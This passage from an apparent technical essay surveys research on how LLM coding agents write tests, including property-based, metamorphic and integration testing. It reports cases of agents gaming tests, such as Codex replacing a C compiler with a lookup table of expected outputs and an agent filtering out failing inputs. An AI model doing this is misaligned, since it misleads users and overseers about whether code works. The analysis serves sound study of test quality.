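Part of the difficulty is that requirements often omit details a test needs. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5,086 written requirements from eight open-source projects and hid the code that fulfilled them. The best combination, Codex running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, wrote a test that passed on the real code in 82.8% of cases. In 33.8% of cases, the test also caught every planted fault that the developers'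 own test caught. Replacing the model with GPT-6 Sol raised the cost almost fivefold and lowered this second figure to 31.3%. Among the tests that passed but missed faults, at least nine in ten fell short where the requirement was vague about the set-up or did not state the expected outcome, which even a stronger model would have to guess.

Tests written by newer models reject most wrong programs but also many correct ones. Lu and colleagues ran model-written tests against 82,579 attempted fixes for 619 issues, which were chosen partly because it was hard to write tests for them. The tests by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.6% of the wrong fixes but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Those by Claude Opus 5 rejected 85.9% and accepted 66.8%. Passing either model's tests multiplies the odds that a fix is correct by between four and five, which is useful evidence but weaker than the tenfold increase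 in the previous section's example. A failure is harder to interpret because the program may be correct, and an agent that changes it to pass the tests may break it.

### Whether agents solve more tasks with their own tests

Agents that write more tests don't clearly solve more problems. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined six models from late 2025 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 created a test file in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8% of them. Kimi K2 Thinking created a test file in 97.6% of tasks and solved 63.4% of the 500. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of testing.

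The researchers therefore also changed the instructions. They asked two models to write at least one new test file, and told two others to write none. The number of tasks solved stayed the same for one model and fell by 5, 9 and 13 for the other three. None of these differences was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks under either instruction, but 27 of them were different tasks. Without new test files, Kimi used about half as many input tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks. Given the uncertainty in that figure, the true loss could be six percentage points, so the study doesn't show that the tests were worthless.

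Many of the test files checked very little. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements per task that printed a value and about five that checked one. The agents apparently used the files to see what the program was doing, which an agent can do just as well without saving a test file. The agents in both groups could also run the project's existing tests.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, tried a stricter arrangement with two agents. The first agent sees the bug report and the unrepaired code, and writes a test. A harness accepts the test only if it fails on the unrepaired code, then freezes it. The second agent writes a fix, receives the output of the frozen test, and can revise the fix up to five times, but can't change the test. The results on SWE-bench Verified depended on who wrote the tests:

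| Source of the tests | Solved by Qwen 3.5 35B | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% | 81.5% |
| Qwen | 57.3% | – |
| Qwen, trained to write tests | 64.1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 85.7% |
| The benchmark itself | 69.4% | 89.7% |

Qwen, a fairly small model, did worse when it used its own tests than when it used none. Only 22% of those tests both failed on the unrepaired code and passed on the reference fix, so most of the feedback was misleading. Training raised that share to 62%, and the tests began to help. The share was 88% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

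The gains come partly from extra attempts, because the agents with tests got more of them than those without. But extra attempts can't explain all of the gains, since Qwen also got them with its own tests and its score fell. GPT-5.6 Sol gained much less on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, where its score rose from 61.6% to only 62.3% with its own tests, but to 73.4% with the benchmark's tests. Tao and colleagues suggest that those tasks involve more separate behaviours, and that a test written around one behaviour leaves the others untested.

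It is unclear how good generated tests must be to help. *REAgent* (2026), another system that repairs code with generated tests, reports better repairs although only 23% to 46% of its tests were correct. Even when generated tests help, a fix that passes them can still be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an experiment with older models in which 50 of 229 fixes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o, passed the generated tests but failed the withheld ones.

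### Luu's comparison of testing instructions

Most people who want better tests from an agent simply ask for them. In September 2026, Dan Luu tested how well this works. Luu asked Codex to write a Rust implementation of Zstd, a compression format with a public specification. Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol at medium and extra high reasoning effort. The prompts were identical except for one addition, such as "Use test-driven development" or the name of a testing library.

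Luu tried 26 versions of the prompt, including one with no addition, and four skills, which are files of instructions that an agent can load while it works. Each of these 30 conditions had 80 runs at each of two effort levels, or 4,800 runs in all. A run succeeded only if the finished program passed every hidden test.

From best to worst, the conditions came out in this order:

| Place | Added instruction |
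|---|---|
| 1–3 | Luu's own short skill; property-based testing; the library Proptest |
| 4–6 | ACL2; Kani; "Make no mistakes" |
| 7–8 | Audit the risky areas and test them with random inputs; audit the code |
| 9 | **Nothing added** |
| 10–16 | The ECC skill; metamorphic testing; TLA+; SMT solvers; Insta; fuzzing; the agent's own choice of technique |
| 17–23 | Mutation testing; Creusot; Rust's built-in tests; rstest; the Trail of Bits skill; Hegel; Spin |
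| 24 | **Test-driven development** |
| 25–30 | QuickCheck; Lean 4; Hegel with its official skill; differential testing; Alloy; Verus |

(Proptest, QuickCheck and Hegel are libraries for property-based tests, which check a general rule on many generated inputs. ACL2, Kani, TLA+, SMT solvers, Creusot, Spin, Lean 4, Alloy and Verus are tools for proving or exhaustively checking properties of a program or a model of it.)

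The runs with an empty instruction did well above average. Luu had predicted some of the other results in writing. He gave 55% odds that test-driven development would do worse than average, 52% that formal tools would not do better, and 95% that "Make no mistakes", which he included as a joke, would not beat the empty instruction. He counts all three predictions as correct, although "Make no mistakes" finished three places above the empty instruction. He found no difference in how the agents behaved under those two conditions and attributes the gap to chance.

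Luu read the agents' work and found that most had written the unit tests they would have written anyway and added a little of the requested technique. Of the 160 runs with QuickCheck, 63 checked only one property. Of the runs with differential testing, 135 did something like it, but none built two complete implementations, and the partial second versions tended to repeat the errors of the first. Agents using formal tools mostly proved facts that had little to do with where the bugs were. Agents using rstest wrote plain tests inside it and ignored its distinctive features. Many tests also used inputs too simple to expose a fault.

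Test-driven development did change how the agents worked. They wrote about twice as many tests, and in 67 of 160 runs they had a failing test before they had written much of the program, compared with none of the runs without instructions. The extra tests were often easy, and the agents were more likely to fail a hidden test on a part of the format that their own tests appeared to cover. Agents given the instruction also did worse than average on a second task, based on the IMAP email protocol specification.

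Results with the skills suggest that longer instructions don't solve the problem. Hegel's official skill raised the cost of a run by 26% at medium effort and 41% at extra high effort, with no gain in correctness. Runs with the popular ECC skill did slightly worse than runs with nothing added, and the gap was that small only because some agents barely used the skill. All 16 runs in which the agent never opened the skill file, or opened it late, succeeded, while the runs it really influenced had below-average results.

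These results come from one model and mainly one task, a specification full of bit-level details that may favor different habits than a web shop would. Luu warns against reading much into the ranking. By a rough calculation, if about half the runs in each condition succeeded, two equally good instructions with 80 runs each would differ by more than 15 percentage points about one time in twenty. With 30 conditions, some would rank near the top or bottom by luck. Luu's observations of the agents' work are stronger evidence than the ranking, because he saw the same superficial use of a technique under nearly every instruction.

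Another objection is that Luu only requested mutation testing in a prompt, which an agent can ignore. His agents mostly made a few changes by hand, or none. A team can instead enforce mutation testing by installing a tool that plants the faults automatically and rejects any change whose tests miss too many of them. Luu's results provide little evidence about that enforced version. This objection seems right, and Luu's own experience fits it. He gets acceptable tests from agents once he has set up a sound structure for them to extend, and he often needs to add only a few sentences of instruction after looking at the first attempt. Another programmer told him that agents wrote decent end-to-end tests only after he had moved the tests into a separate package with its own rules.

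### Writing the tests first

In test-driven development, also called red/green development, the programmer writes a test, runs it to see it fail (red), and then writes code until it passes (green). Its advocates can reasonably object to Luu's table, because in most of those runs the agent had no failing test before it wrote the bulk of the program, and very few runs followed the short alternating steps that the method calls for. The experiment measured the effect of telling an agent to "use test-driven development", not the effect of the practice itself.

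When the test is written first, the agent can't copy the expected value from the code's output, because no code exists yet. The red step then rules out a test that passes whatever the program does. Writing the test first also gives the agent a concrete target before it commits to its own interpretation. The two-agent system of Tao and colleagues is in effect red/green development in which a machine enforces the red step, and it improved a strong model's results on SWE-bench Verified by four percentage points.

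The red step is most informative when someone fixes a bug, because a test that fails on the existing code probably detects at least part of the bug. With a new function, every test fails at first, including `split(100, 3) == [33, 33, 33]`, so the failure doesn't show that the expected value is right. An agent building a "Send" button can test that the button exists, watch the test fail, add the button and see the test pass, without checking that anything gets sent.

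The programmer Yossi Kreinin suggested to Luu another drawback of writing tests first. Before writing the code, one knows less about which parts will be difficult, so the tests tend to miss the hard cases. That fits the easy tests in Luu's runs, but it doesn't explain why some agents with other instructions wrote equally easy ones.

The comparison by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, with its 25% against 14%, supports hiding the code from the test writer. It supports writing tests first only because that is one way of doing so. They call the better method test-driven, but the programs under test already existed in both cases, and the difference was whether the model had seen them. A test writer who starts after the code is finished, and never looks at it, should get the same benefit.

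### Separate test writers and human approval

The other way is to have a second agent with a fresh context write the tests. It receives the specification and the names of the functions to call, but not the code or the first agent's reasoning. It can work before, after or alongside the first agent. The first agent should then receive the tests in a form it can't edit.

Using a separate agent to write the tests doesn't prevent every shared mistake. Two copies of one model may misread an ambiguous request in the same way, a risk that Tao and colleagues acknowledge for their two agents. Luu's results don't show a benefit from separation. When he asked for an audit of the finished code, 42 of 160 runs used an independent agent, and those runs did worse than the rest. This isn't strong evidence against separation, because the agents may have called for help mainly when they were in trouble. His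 own skill, which came first, also asked for fresh-context checks, but the agents almost never made them. The evidence for separation is better than the evidence against it, provided that the test writer is good, but the user is better off without one as weak as the untrained Qwen.

Under either arrangement, if nobody has written down the expected result, only someone who knows what the code is meant to do can supply it. Charoosaei and colleagues warn against accepting generated tests without manual checks, and Konstantinou and colleagues conclude in a 2024 study that people need to inspect every assertion a model suggests. Neither group measured how many wrong values a person would catch. The decline of human code review suggests that reviewers who face hundreds of assertions will probably start to approve them unread.

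It is more realistic to ask for approval of a few expected results, in a form that takes a minute to read. An agent could send the restaurant's accountant this table before it writes any code:

| Bill in cents | People | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 34, 33, 33 |
| 101 | 3 | 34, 34, 33 |
| 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 100 | 0 | refuse |

The accountant doesn't need to know Python to object to the third row, where one guest pays nothing. The agent's time is best spent finding rows like that, where a reasonable person might expect a different answer. It can then turn the approved rows into tests and check routine cases against a reference program or a general rule.

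## Choosing inputs and properties that wrong programs fail

The accountant's table gives the agent expected results it can trust, but a test using them can still miss bugs if the bill is badly chosen. Almost any attempt at `split`, for example, correctly divides 90 cents among three people. The working rule is to list the wrong programs an agent might plausibly write, then pick inputs for which their results differ from the correct program's.

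Here are four plausible wrong versions of `split`, with their wrong results in bold:

| Version | `split(90, 3)` | `split(100, 3)` | `split(101, 3)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | [30, 30, 30] | [34, 33, 33] | [34, 34, 33] |
| Drops the leftover cents | [30, 30, 30] | **[33, 33, 33]** | **[33, 33, 33]** |
| Gives all leftover cents to the first person | [30, 30, 30] | [34, 33, 33] | **[35, 33, 33]** |
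| Rounds each share and charges the last person the rest | [30, 30, 30] | **[33, 33, 34]** | [34, 34, 33] |
| Puts the larger shares last | [30, 30, 30] | **[33, 33, 34]** | **[33, 34, 34]** |

All four wrong versions pass the test with the 90-cent bill. The version that gives every leftover cent to the first person also passes with the 100-cent bill, and the version that rounds also passes with the 101-cent bill. Testing both of these bills exposes all four versions, and adding more bills that divide evenly would not improve the tests.

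Luu's agents, which were implementing the Zstd compression format, often picked test inputs that hid their mistakes. Zstd can store a block of data as four separate streams, which the decoder must reassemble in order. Some agents tested this with four identical streams, so a program that swapped two of them would still have passed. Agents also often reversed the order of the bits and tested it with palindromes, which read the same in both directions. In one run, the agent listed the reversal as a risk, worked out expected results separately and audited its code, but still missed the bug because its test input was a palindrome.

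Tests that use small numbers can miss a fault too. One count in the format equals the first byte, plus 256 times the second, plus 32,512. Many agents wrote a bitwise OR in place of the last plus sign. OR combines binary digits without carrying, so the two formulas agree whenever the second byte is 0, and a test of the smallest possible count would pass with either. If the first byte is 0 and the second is 1, the count should be 32,768, but the formula with OR gives 32,512.

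Luu's instruction file contained a version of the working rule. For each risky area, the agent was to state the likely mistakes and alternative readings, then find a check that distinguishes them, preferably with asymmetric inputs and values on both sides of a boundary. The agents were fairly good at naming risky areas but worse at finding such checks, so it makes sense to have an agent write the wrong program that a test is meant to catch and confirm that the test fails on it.

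### Four rules that leave one answer

A list of mistakes helps only with the mistakes someone thought of. The other approach is to state rules that every correct output must obey, whatever the input. The specification for `split` already contains four such rules: there are n shares, they add up to the correct sum, they differ by at most one cent, and the largest come first.

Only one list of whole numbers obeys all four rules. Since no two shares differ by more than one cent, everyone pays either q or q + 1 cents, for some whole number q. If k people pay the higher amount, with k smaller than n, the bill comes to nq + k. This is division with a remainder, so q must be `total // n` and k must be the remainder. The last rule puts the k larger shares first. For 100 cents and three people, q is 33 and k is 1.

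Each rule is necessary. Without it, a wrong answer to `split(100, 3)` gets through:

| Rule left out | Wrong answer that obeys the other three |
|---|---|
| n shares | [50, 50] |
| Correct sum | [33, 33, 33] |
| Spread of at most one cent | [100, 0, 0] |
| Largest first | [33, 34, 33] |

The argument also depends on the amounts being whole cents. The list [33.5, 33.5, 33] satisfies all four rules, so the test also has to check that each amount is a whole number.

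Few programs have rules this complete. A common test of a sorting function checks only that the output is in order. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, point out that a sort that drops elements still passes. So does one that always returns an empty list. A second rule, that the output contains the same elements as the input, excludes both. It's worth looking for the easiest output to produce that a set of rules allows, because an agent that aims only to pass the tests may find it too.

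### Property-based tests

A property-based test checks rules like these on many generated inputs. The Haskell library QuickCheck introduced the method in 2000, and Hypothesis is the best-known library for Python. With Hypothesis, the test of `split` looks like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.integers(0, 100_000), st.integers(1, 50))
def test_split_rules(total, n):
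    shares = split(total, n)
    assert all(type(s) is int for s in shares)
    assert len(shares) == n
    assert sum(shares) == total
    assert max(shares) - min(shares) <= 1
    assert shares == sorted(shares, reverse=True)
```

The line that starts with `@given` is the *generator*. It draws a bill of up to 1,000 dollars and a party of up to 50 people, and Hypothesis runs the test on 100 such draws by default. The assertions are the oracle. In general terms, the test samples from the claim

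for every input x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

where pre(x) means that x is a valid input, and P(x, f(x)) means that the output f(x) obeys the rules for x. A pass means only that no sampled input broke a rule.

The lookup table from the first section can't pass this test. The generator can draw about five million different bills, and each new row in the table fixes only one of them. To fill in the whole table, the agent would need a correct `split`. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of large programming tasks, reports a full-scale example of such a table. When asked to write a C compiler, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Generated inputs protect against this only if they change between runs. If a team fixes the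 random seed, every run draws the same 100 bills, and an agent could in principle memorise them.

When a test fails, Hypothesis *shrinks* the input by looking for a simpler one that still fails. The `split` that drops leftover cents might first fail on 48,213 cents for 17 people. Shrinking reduces that to one cent for two people, where the function returns [0, 0] and the missing cent is obvious. For the version that gives all the leftovers to the first person, the input shrinks to two cents for three people.

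Agents seem to benefit from this as people do. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave language models one chance to repair programs that had failed a test. On hard competition problems, 28.1% of the programs were correct before the repair. That rose to 32.0% when the model saw the input, the expected output and the actual output, and to 36.2% when the feedback described the same failure as a broken rule. Short failing inputs also helped more than long ones. On easy problems, the shortest input raised the share solved by 13.2 percentage points and the longest by 9.1. On hard problems, the gains were 4.0 and 2.2 points. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably handle long inputs better.

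### Metamorphic tests

For some programs, nobody can write rules that fully determine the output. A *metamorphic test* instead runs the program twice, on inputs that differ in a known way, and checks how the two outputs relate. For example, a test of a sine function can check that sin(x) equals sin(π − x) without knowing either value in advance.

For `split`, adding n cents to the bill should raise every share by one cent. The lookup table fails this test when a bill is missing from it. But the version that drops leftover cents passes, because it drops the same remainder from both bills. Direct rules are usually stronger where they exist, because a relation between two outputs can hold even when both are wrong.

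The method works better for software such as the engines that run language models. A response has no single right value, but it should not depend on which other requests the engine is handling or on whether the user receives it word by word. Naziri and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write tests for ten large programs, including two such engines, and the tests included both of these relations. About 21% of the tests compared two runs of the same program, another 19% compared the program with a different implementation, and just over half checked a single output against a condition.

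### Generating inputs that reach the hard code

Random numbers work for `split` because every pair in the chosen ranges is a valid bill. But random bytes almost never form a valid Zstd file, so the decoder rejects them at one of its first checks, and more random files would mostly exercise the same few lines. *SDLLMFuzz* (2026) describes the same problem for compilers and other programs whose input has a strict structure.

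When Luu told his agents to use fuzzing, which means testing with randomised inputs, most sent random bytes or valid files with random changes, and the programs rejected most of those inputs. In 10 of the 160 runs, the agent generated random inputs with a valid structure. Five of those ten runs found real bugs, some far from trivial. Five is a small number, but no other use of fuzzing in those runs came close.

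A structured generator follows the rules of the format and randomises only what the rules leave open. One test in the study by Naziri and colleagues checked cronie, which runs jobs on Linux machines at set times. Each job has a line with five fields, for the minute, hour, day, month and weekday, and a field can hold a number, a range, a step or a list of these. Random text would hardly ever form a valid line, so the generator draws each kind of field within its limits and, as the manual requires, never draws a range that runs backwards. The agent wrote both the generator and a 92-line model of the manual that computes when the job should run. The test failed on a line with `*/2` in the weekday field. According to the manual, that means every second day from Sunday, but cronie's list of run times also included midnight on a Monday.

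Even valid inputs can miss a rare fault. If one draw in a hundred triggers it, a run of 100 draws misses it 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). At one draw in a thousand, the run misses it 90% of the time. More draws help, but it is usually more efficient to steer the generator towards cases likely to expose faults, such as empty lists, repeated values or numbers near a limit.

The generator can also exclude the inputs that would trigger a bug. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and had agents write property-based tests from the documentation. They examined samples of the bugs the tests had missed. In 31% of these cases, the agent had told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and in another 31% the input range was wrong. A generator for `split` that draws parties of only one or two people would have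 too narrow a range. At most one cent would be left over, so the test couldn't expose the version that gives all the leftover cents to the first person.

A filter is suspect when an agent adds it after a failure. While testing a function in the machine learning library PyTorch, Claude Opus 5 found and reported inputs that made the function fail, but its final test no longer generated such inputs. Another filter, in the same study's test of the PostgreSQL database, skips every query that the server rejects, so the test would still pass if the server wrongly rejected a valid query. Reviewers of a property-based test should read the generator as carefully as the assertions.

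### How well models write property-based tests

Models can now find real bugs in mature software this way. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages, and it filed 984 bug reports. The researchers discarded the 20% that a model had ranked lowest, reviewed 50 of the rest, and judged 56% of those valid, at a cost of about ten dollars per valid bug. In NumPy, the standard library for numerical work, a function that should return only non-negative random numbers sometimes returned negative ones. In another package, a function that should split a dictionary into chunks returned the first chunk over and over. The agent found this by testing whether the chunks add up to the original dictionary. That test would have passed if the dictionary had fit into one chunk.

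Naziri and colleagues used the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on harder targets, such as databases and compilers, and reported 180 bugs. By the time of writing, maintainers had confirmed 109, including 65 that nobody outside the project had reported before, and rejected three. Of the 180 bugs, 24 were crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. The rest were wrong results, which a test can detect only if it checks the output against a rule for what is correct.

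The low rejection rate came after heavy filtering. When the researchers sampled 30 raw test failures, only nine pointed to real faults. Many of the rest came from testing properties the program had never promised. In one example from Maaz and colleagues, the agent tested a date library against the plausible rule that Easter falls on a Sunday. The function returned other weekdays for some years in the Julian calendar, and the maintainers replied that this was intended. After a failure like this, the agent should ask whether the specification requires the property before editing any code.

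How much an agent tests depends heavily on the request. In the experiment by Jing and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 found 39% of the planted bugs when asked for a test that fails, and it typically stopped after one bug. It found 81% when told to use Hypothesis and cover the documented specification. With the second kind of prompt, each model found between 42% and 83% of the bugs. Two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, did worse with it than with the first, though DeepSeek's small drop may be due to chance.

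Different tasks and instructions may explain why this result seems to contradict Luu's finding that naming a technique changed little. Jing and colleagues asked their agents only to write tests, and told them to cover the whole specification. The researchers think that instruction probably mattered more than Hypothesis, though they can't separate the two effects. Luu's agents had a program to finish, and often stopped after one or two simple properties.

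Worked examples are still useful alongside property-based tests, because each can catch faults that the other misses. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for 16 faulty programs (*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*). Each kind caught 11 of the faults, and together they caught 13. With so few programs, this is only an indication, but it makes sense because a generator can try thousands of ordinary values, which a person won't do, yet may never draw the one odd value that a person would think of.

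### Inputs that must be refused

All the tests in this section so far use valid input. Many programs must also reject invalid input, but test suites tend to include few tests for this. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, only about 6% of the property-based tests were mainly meant to check that a program rejects input.

Anthropic's C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, shows what such a gap can lead to. It passed all of its developers' tests from the GCC torture suite, a set of more than 900 C programs. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on the tests in *SpecBench*, it passed 97.8% of the 46 tests of single language features, but only 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests. It handled over 97% of valid programs correctly, so at least 43 of the 50 held-out failures must have come from the 61 tests that contain invalid C. The compiler accepted a call with three arguments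 to a function that takes two, a `break` outside any loop, and a line that stores the word "hello" in a numeric variable.

The torture suite checks only that valid programs produce the right output, so it can't catch a compiler that fails to report errors in invalid ones. Zhao and colleagues classify this failure as reward hacking, but nothing in their account suggests that the agent exploited anything, and the missing tests are enough to explain it. The fault matters little to someone who only compiles programs that already work, but a programmer writing new code relies on the compiler to catch these mistakes. GCC already served as the reference for valid programs and could have done the same for invalid ones. The test would give both compilers an invalid program and check that both report an error.

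The working rule applies to refusals as well. A good invalid input breaks one rule and is otherwise normal, so that the program can have only one reason to refuse it:

```python
import pytest

@pytest.mark.parametrize("n", [0, -2])
def test_refuses_fewer_than_one_person(n):
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        split(100, n)
```

The test accepts only `ValueError`. If it accepted any error, the lookup table would pass because it raises an error for every bill it doesn't contain. The one-line `split` would pass with zero people because Python raises an error on division by zero. The specification therefore has to state which error the function should raise, or the test will fail correct programs that reject the input in another way.

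Each input that the program must refuse should be paired with a similar one that it must accept, because a function that refuses everything would pass the test above. Here the accepted input is a party of one. Invalid inputs also tend to raise questions that nobody has answered. For example, a bill of minus 100 cents might be a mistake or a refund, and the agent can't tell which from the code.

### Effects that a return value doesn't show

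An assertion on a return value also misses anything else the program does. One service in the experiment by Sion and April must not charge a customer twice when an app repeats a payment request after a timeout. The app sends an identifier with each payment, and the server uses it to recognise a repeat. The specification ties the identifier to the user. A plausible wrong program ties it to the login session instead, which fails if the user logs in again between the two attempts. Sion and April planted this fault and a similar one, and the tests written by the agent that built the service missed them in all ten trials. A verifier with a fresh context caught them in six. A test for this fault needs one user, two sessions and one identifier, and it has to count the payments in the database because both calls may well return "paid".

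Tests also need limits on time and memory. A `split` that hands out one cent at a time gives the right shares for any restaurant bill, but would take hours on a total of a trillion cents. A test catches this only if it includes a large input and stops the program after a set time. Tanaka and colleagues, for instance, counted any run longer than 15 seconds as a failure.

Security rules combine several of these problems, because attackers deliberately choose inputs that ordinary users never send. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) had models write programs that reassemble network messages from fragments. Three programs by the model Kimi 2.6 passed every visible test, yet 22 of 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded. The programs sorted and joined the fragments without checking for overlaps, although the protocol description included a rule about them. The visible tests checked that programs reassembled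 messages correctly, but no test required a program to reject its input.

Other attacks need only one unusual character. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a function that writes messages to a log. The function produces the right output for ordinary messages but copies line breaks unchanged, so an attacker can send one message that looks like two log entries. A test can send a message with a line break and check that the log grows by one entry.

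Agents can often identify such weaknesses in code they wrote themselves. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), every agent tested copied insecure patterns from the surrounding code, and warnings against copying bugs reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When the agents reviewed their own work, they identified the vulnerability in about 70% of reviews. So it is probably worth asking an agent to list possible attacks on the code in a separate step, then write a test for each one.

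Some security faults have no input that reveals them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 cases in which an agent's code passed its checks but failed the security purpose of the task. In ten of them, the agent had written a password, signing key or similar secret into the code. The login logic around the secret was often correct, and would behave the same way in any test as it would if the secret were stored safely. A tool that scans the source for secrets finds these faults far more easily than a test that runs the program.

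## What integration tests must check

Even if a unit test shows that `split` divides a bill correctly, a guest may still pay the wrong amount, because that amount also depends on the code that adds the tip, takes the payment and prints the receipt. Integration tests must therefore check that the parts work together. They must also check that the part someone requested is the part that runs, because agents have delivered software in which it wasn't.

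### Features that work only one at a time

Suppose the agent adds a class for bills. Its `add_tip` method should add a tip to the bill and return the new total:

```python
class Bill:
    def __init__(self, total):
        self.total = total

    def add_tip(self, percent):
        return self.total + self.total * percent // 100

    def shares(self, n):
        return split(self.total, n)
```

One test adds a 10% tip to a bill of 9,000 cents and expects 9,900. Another splits 9,000 cents among three people and expects 3,000 each. Both pass. But `add_tip` never stores the new total, so guests who add a tip and then split the bill pay no tip. Only a test that uses both features exposes this:

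```python
def test_guests_share_the_tip():
    bill = Bill(9000)
    bill.add_tip(10)
    assert bill.shares(3) == [3300, 3300, 3300]
```

This is a small case of *feature isolation*, where features work one at a time and fail when used together. SpecBench, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues in which Codex stored a compiler's outputs in a table, shows how common the problem is in large programs. Each of its 30 tasks asks for a complete program, from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each exercise one feature. Once it has finished, the researchers run held-out tests that combine those features. The reference program passes both sets, so the tests don't contradict each other. The main measure is a simple difference:

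gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, for example, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones under each of three strategies for improving its program over many rounds.

One task was to write a database that answers SQL queries. The visible tests checked separately that the program could join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A typical held-out query combined all three by joining employees with their departments, grouping them by a column from the joined table, and filtering the result. One agent had written a separate handler for each operation, and the handlers shared no record of which columns existed, so the grouping code couldn't find the column that the join had added. Its program passed 100% of the visible tests but only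 35% of the held-out ones.

The C compiler that was really a lookup table scored 97 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones. It came from a run in which a search program called AIDE had the agent write many versions and favoured those with the best visible scores. AIDE dropped an earlier version, a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, in favour of the table. Anyone who asks several agents to write the same program and keeps the version that passes the most tests runs the same risk.

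Such deliberate exploits were rare, though. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that feature isolation and missed edge cases accounted for far more of the failures.

### Whether the gap measures gaming or difficulty

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the reward hacking gap and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the tests. That seems too strong, because an honest programmer would also have a gap. Combinations of features are harder to get right than single features. Suppose each feature works in nine out of ten situations, and the agent has fixed everything the visible tests found. The visible pass rate is then 100%. If the faults are independent, a held-out test that needs four features to work at once passes with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, which leaves a gap of 34 points without any gaming.

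Difficulty also fits the results for different models better than willingness to cheat does. In SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps, but in the public-score study by Chen and colleagues, stronger models cheated more. If the gap mostly measured willingness to cheat, one might expect the same order in both. Zhao and colleagues themselves describe feature isolation as emerging without deliberate hacking.

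A few of the held-out tests also check things other than combinations. For example, some of the C compiler tests check that it rejects invalid programs, which the visible tests don't cover. The held-out pass rate is more useful than the gap, because even a gap of zero doesn't prove quality. Some C compilers in the study had no gap because they didn't work at all.

One experiment helps separate the two explanations. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combinations to the visible set and left the held-out tests unchanged. This should have closed the gap if the agent could build the combinations but had no reason to. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks. They conclude that richer tests help when the agent can build the combinations and only lacks a signal to do so, and can backfire when the combinations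 are too hard for it.

Even the SQL result is less reliable than it looks, because that task has only 11 held-out tests. Each test is worth about nine percentage points, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap between the visible and held-out pass rates can also shrink without the program getting any better, because harder visible tests lower the visible pass rate.

The cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to release the software, because the program fails in use either way, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. An agent that lacked the signal needs tests of combinations, while one that finds the combinations too difficult probably needs a smaller task, a better starting design or a stronger model. The models tested here, such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the strongest, so current gaps on these tasks are probably smaller.

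### How the gap grows, and which features to combine

Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. (The paper's abstract gives 28.) Length is a poor predictor of the gap in any single run, since it explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small programs have features that are hard to combine, and some large ones divide neatly into parts.

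Part of the growth may come from thinner testing. Tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines have 53 visible tests on average, or roughly ten per thousand lines, while those with programs over 25,000 lines have 54, or roughly one per thousand. Testing also gets thinner in any project where the code grows faster than the test suite, which can easily happen when an agent writes thousands of lines in an afternoon.

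Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so testing every combination is impractical. It makes sense to start with features that share state, meaning they read or change the same stored data. In the bill example, `add_tip` should change the total and `shares` reads it, so they belong in one test. The colour of the receipt is unrelated to both, so that test can leave it out. An agent can list which features write and which read each important piece of data, then test each writer followed by each reader.

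The order of events can matter too. The specification for the bill splitter doesn't cover who pays the difference if one guest adds a tip after another has already paid, so the agent should ask before it writes the test.

Some faults appear only when a test includes two of the same kind of thing. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading application that Weber built with a coding assistant, without writing any code by hand. In its most severe fault, edits to one exam showed up in another because of a hidden assumption about how the program identified questions. Several hundred tests passed despite this fault, and a person looking at the screen eventually noticed it. The fault is the reverse of feature isolation, because the exams shared data that should have been separate. A test that opens two exams with the same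 question numbers, edits one and rereads the other would probably have caught it. A program for a restaurant needs the same kind of test, using two tables instead of two exams.

### A library that nobody calls

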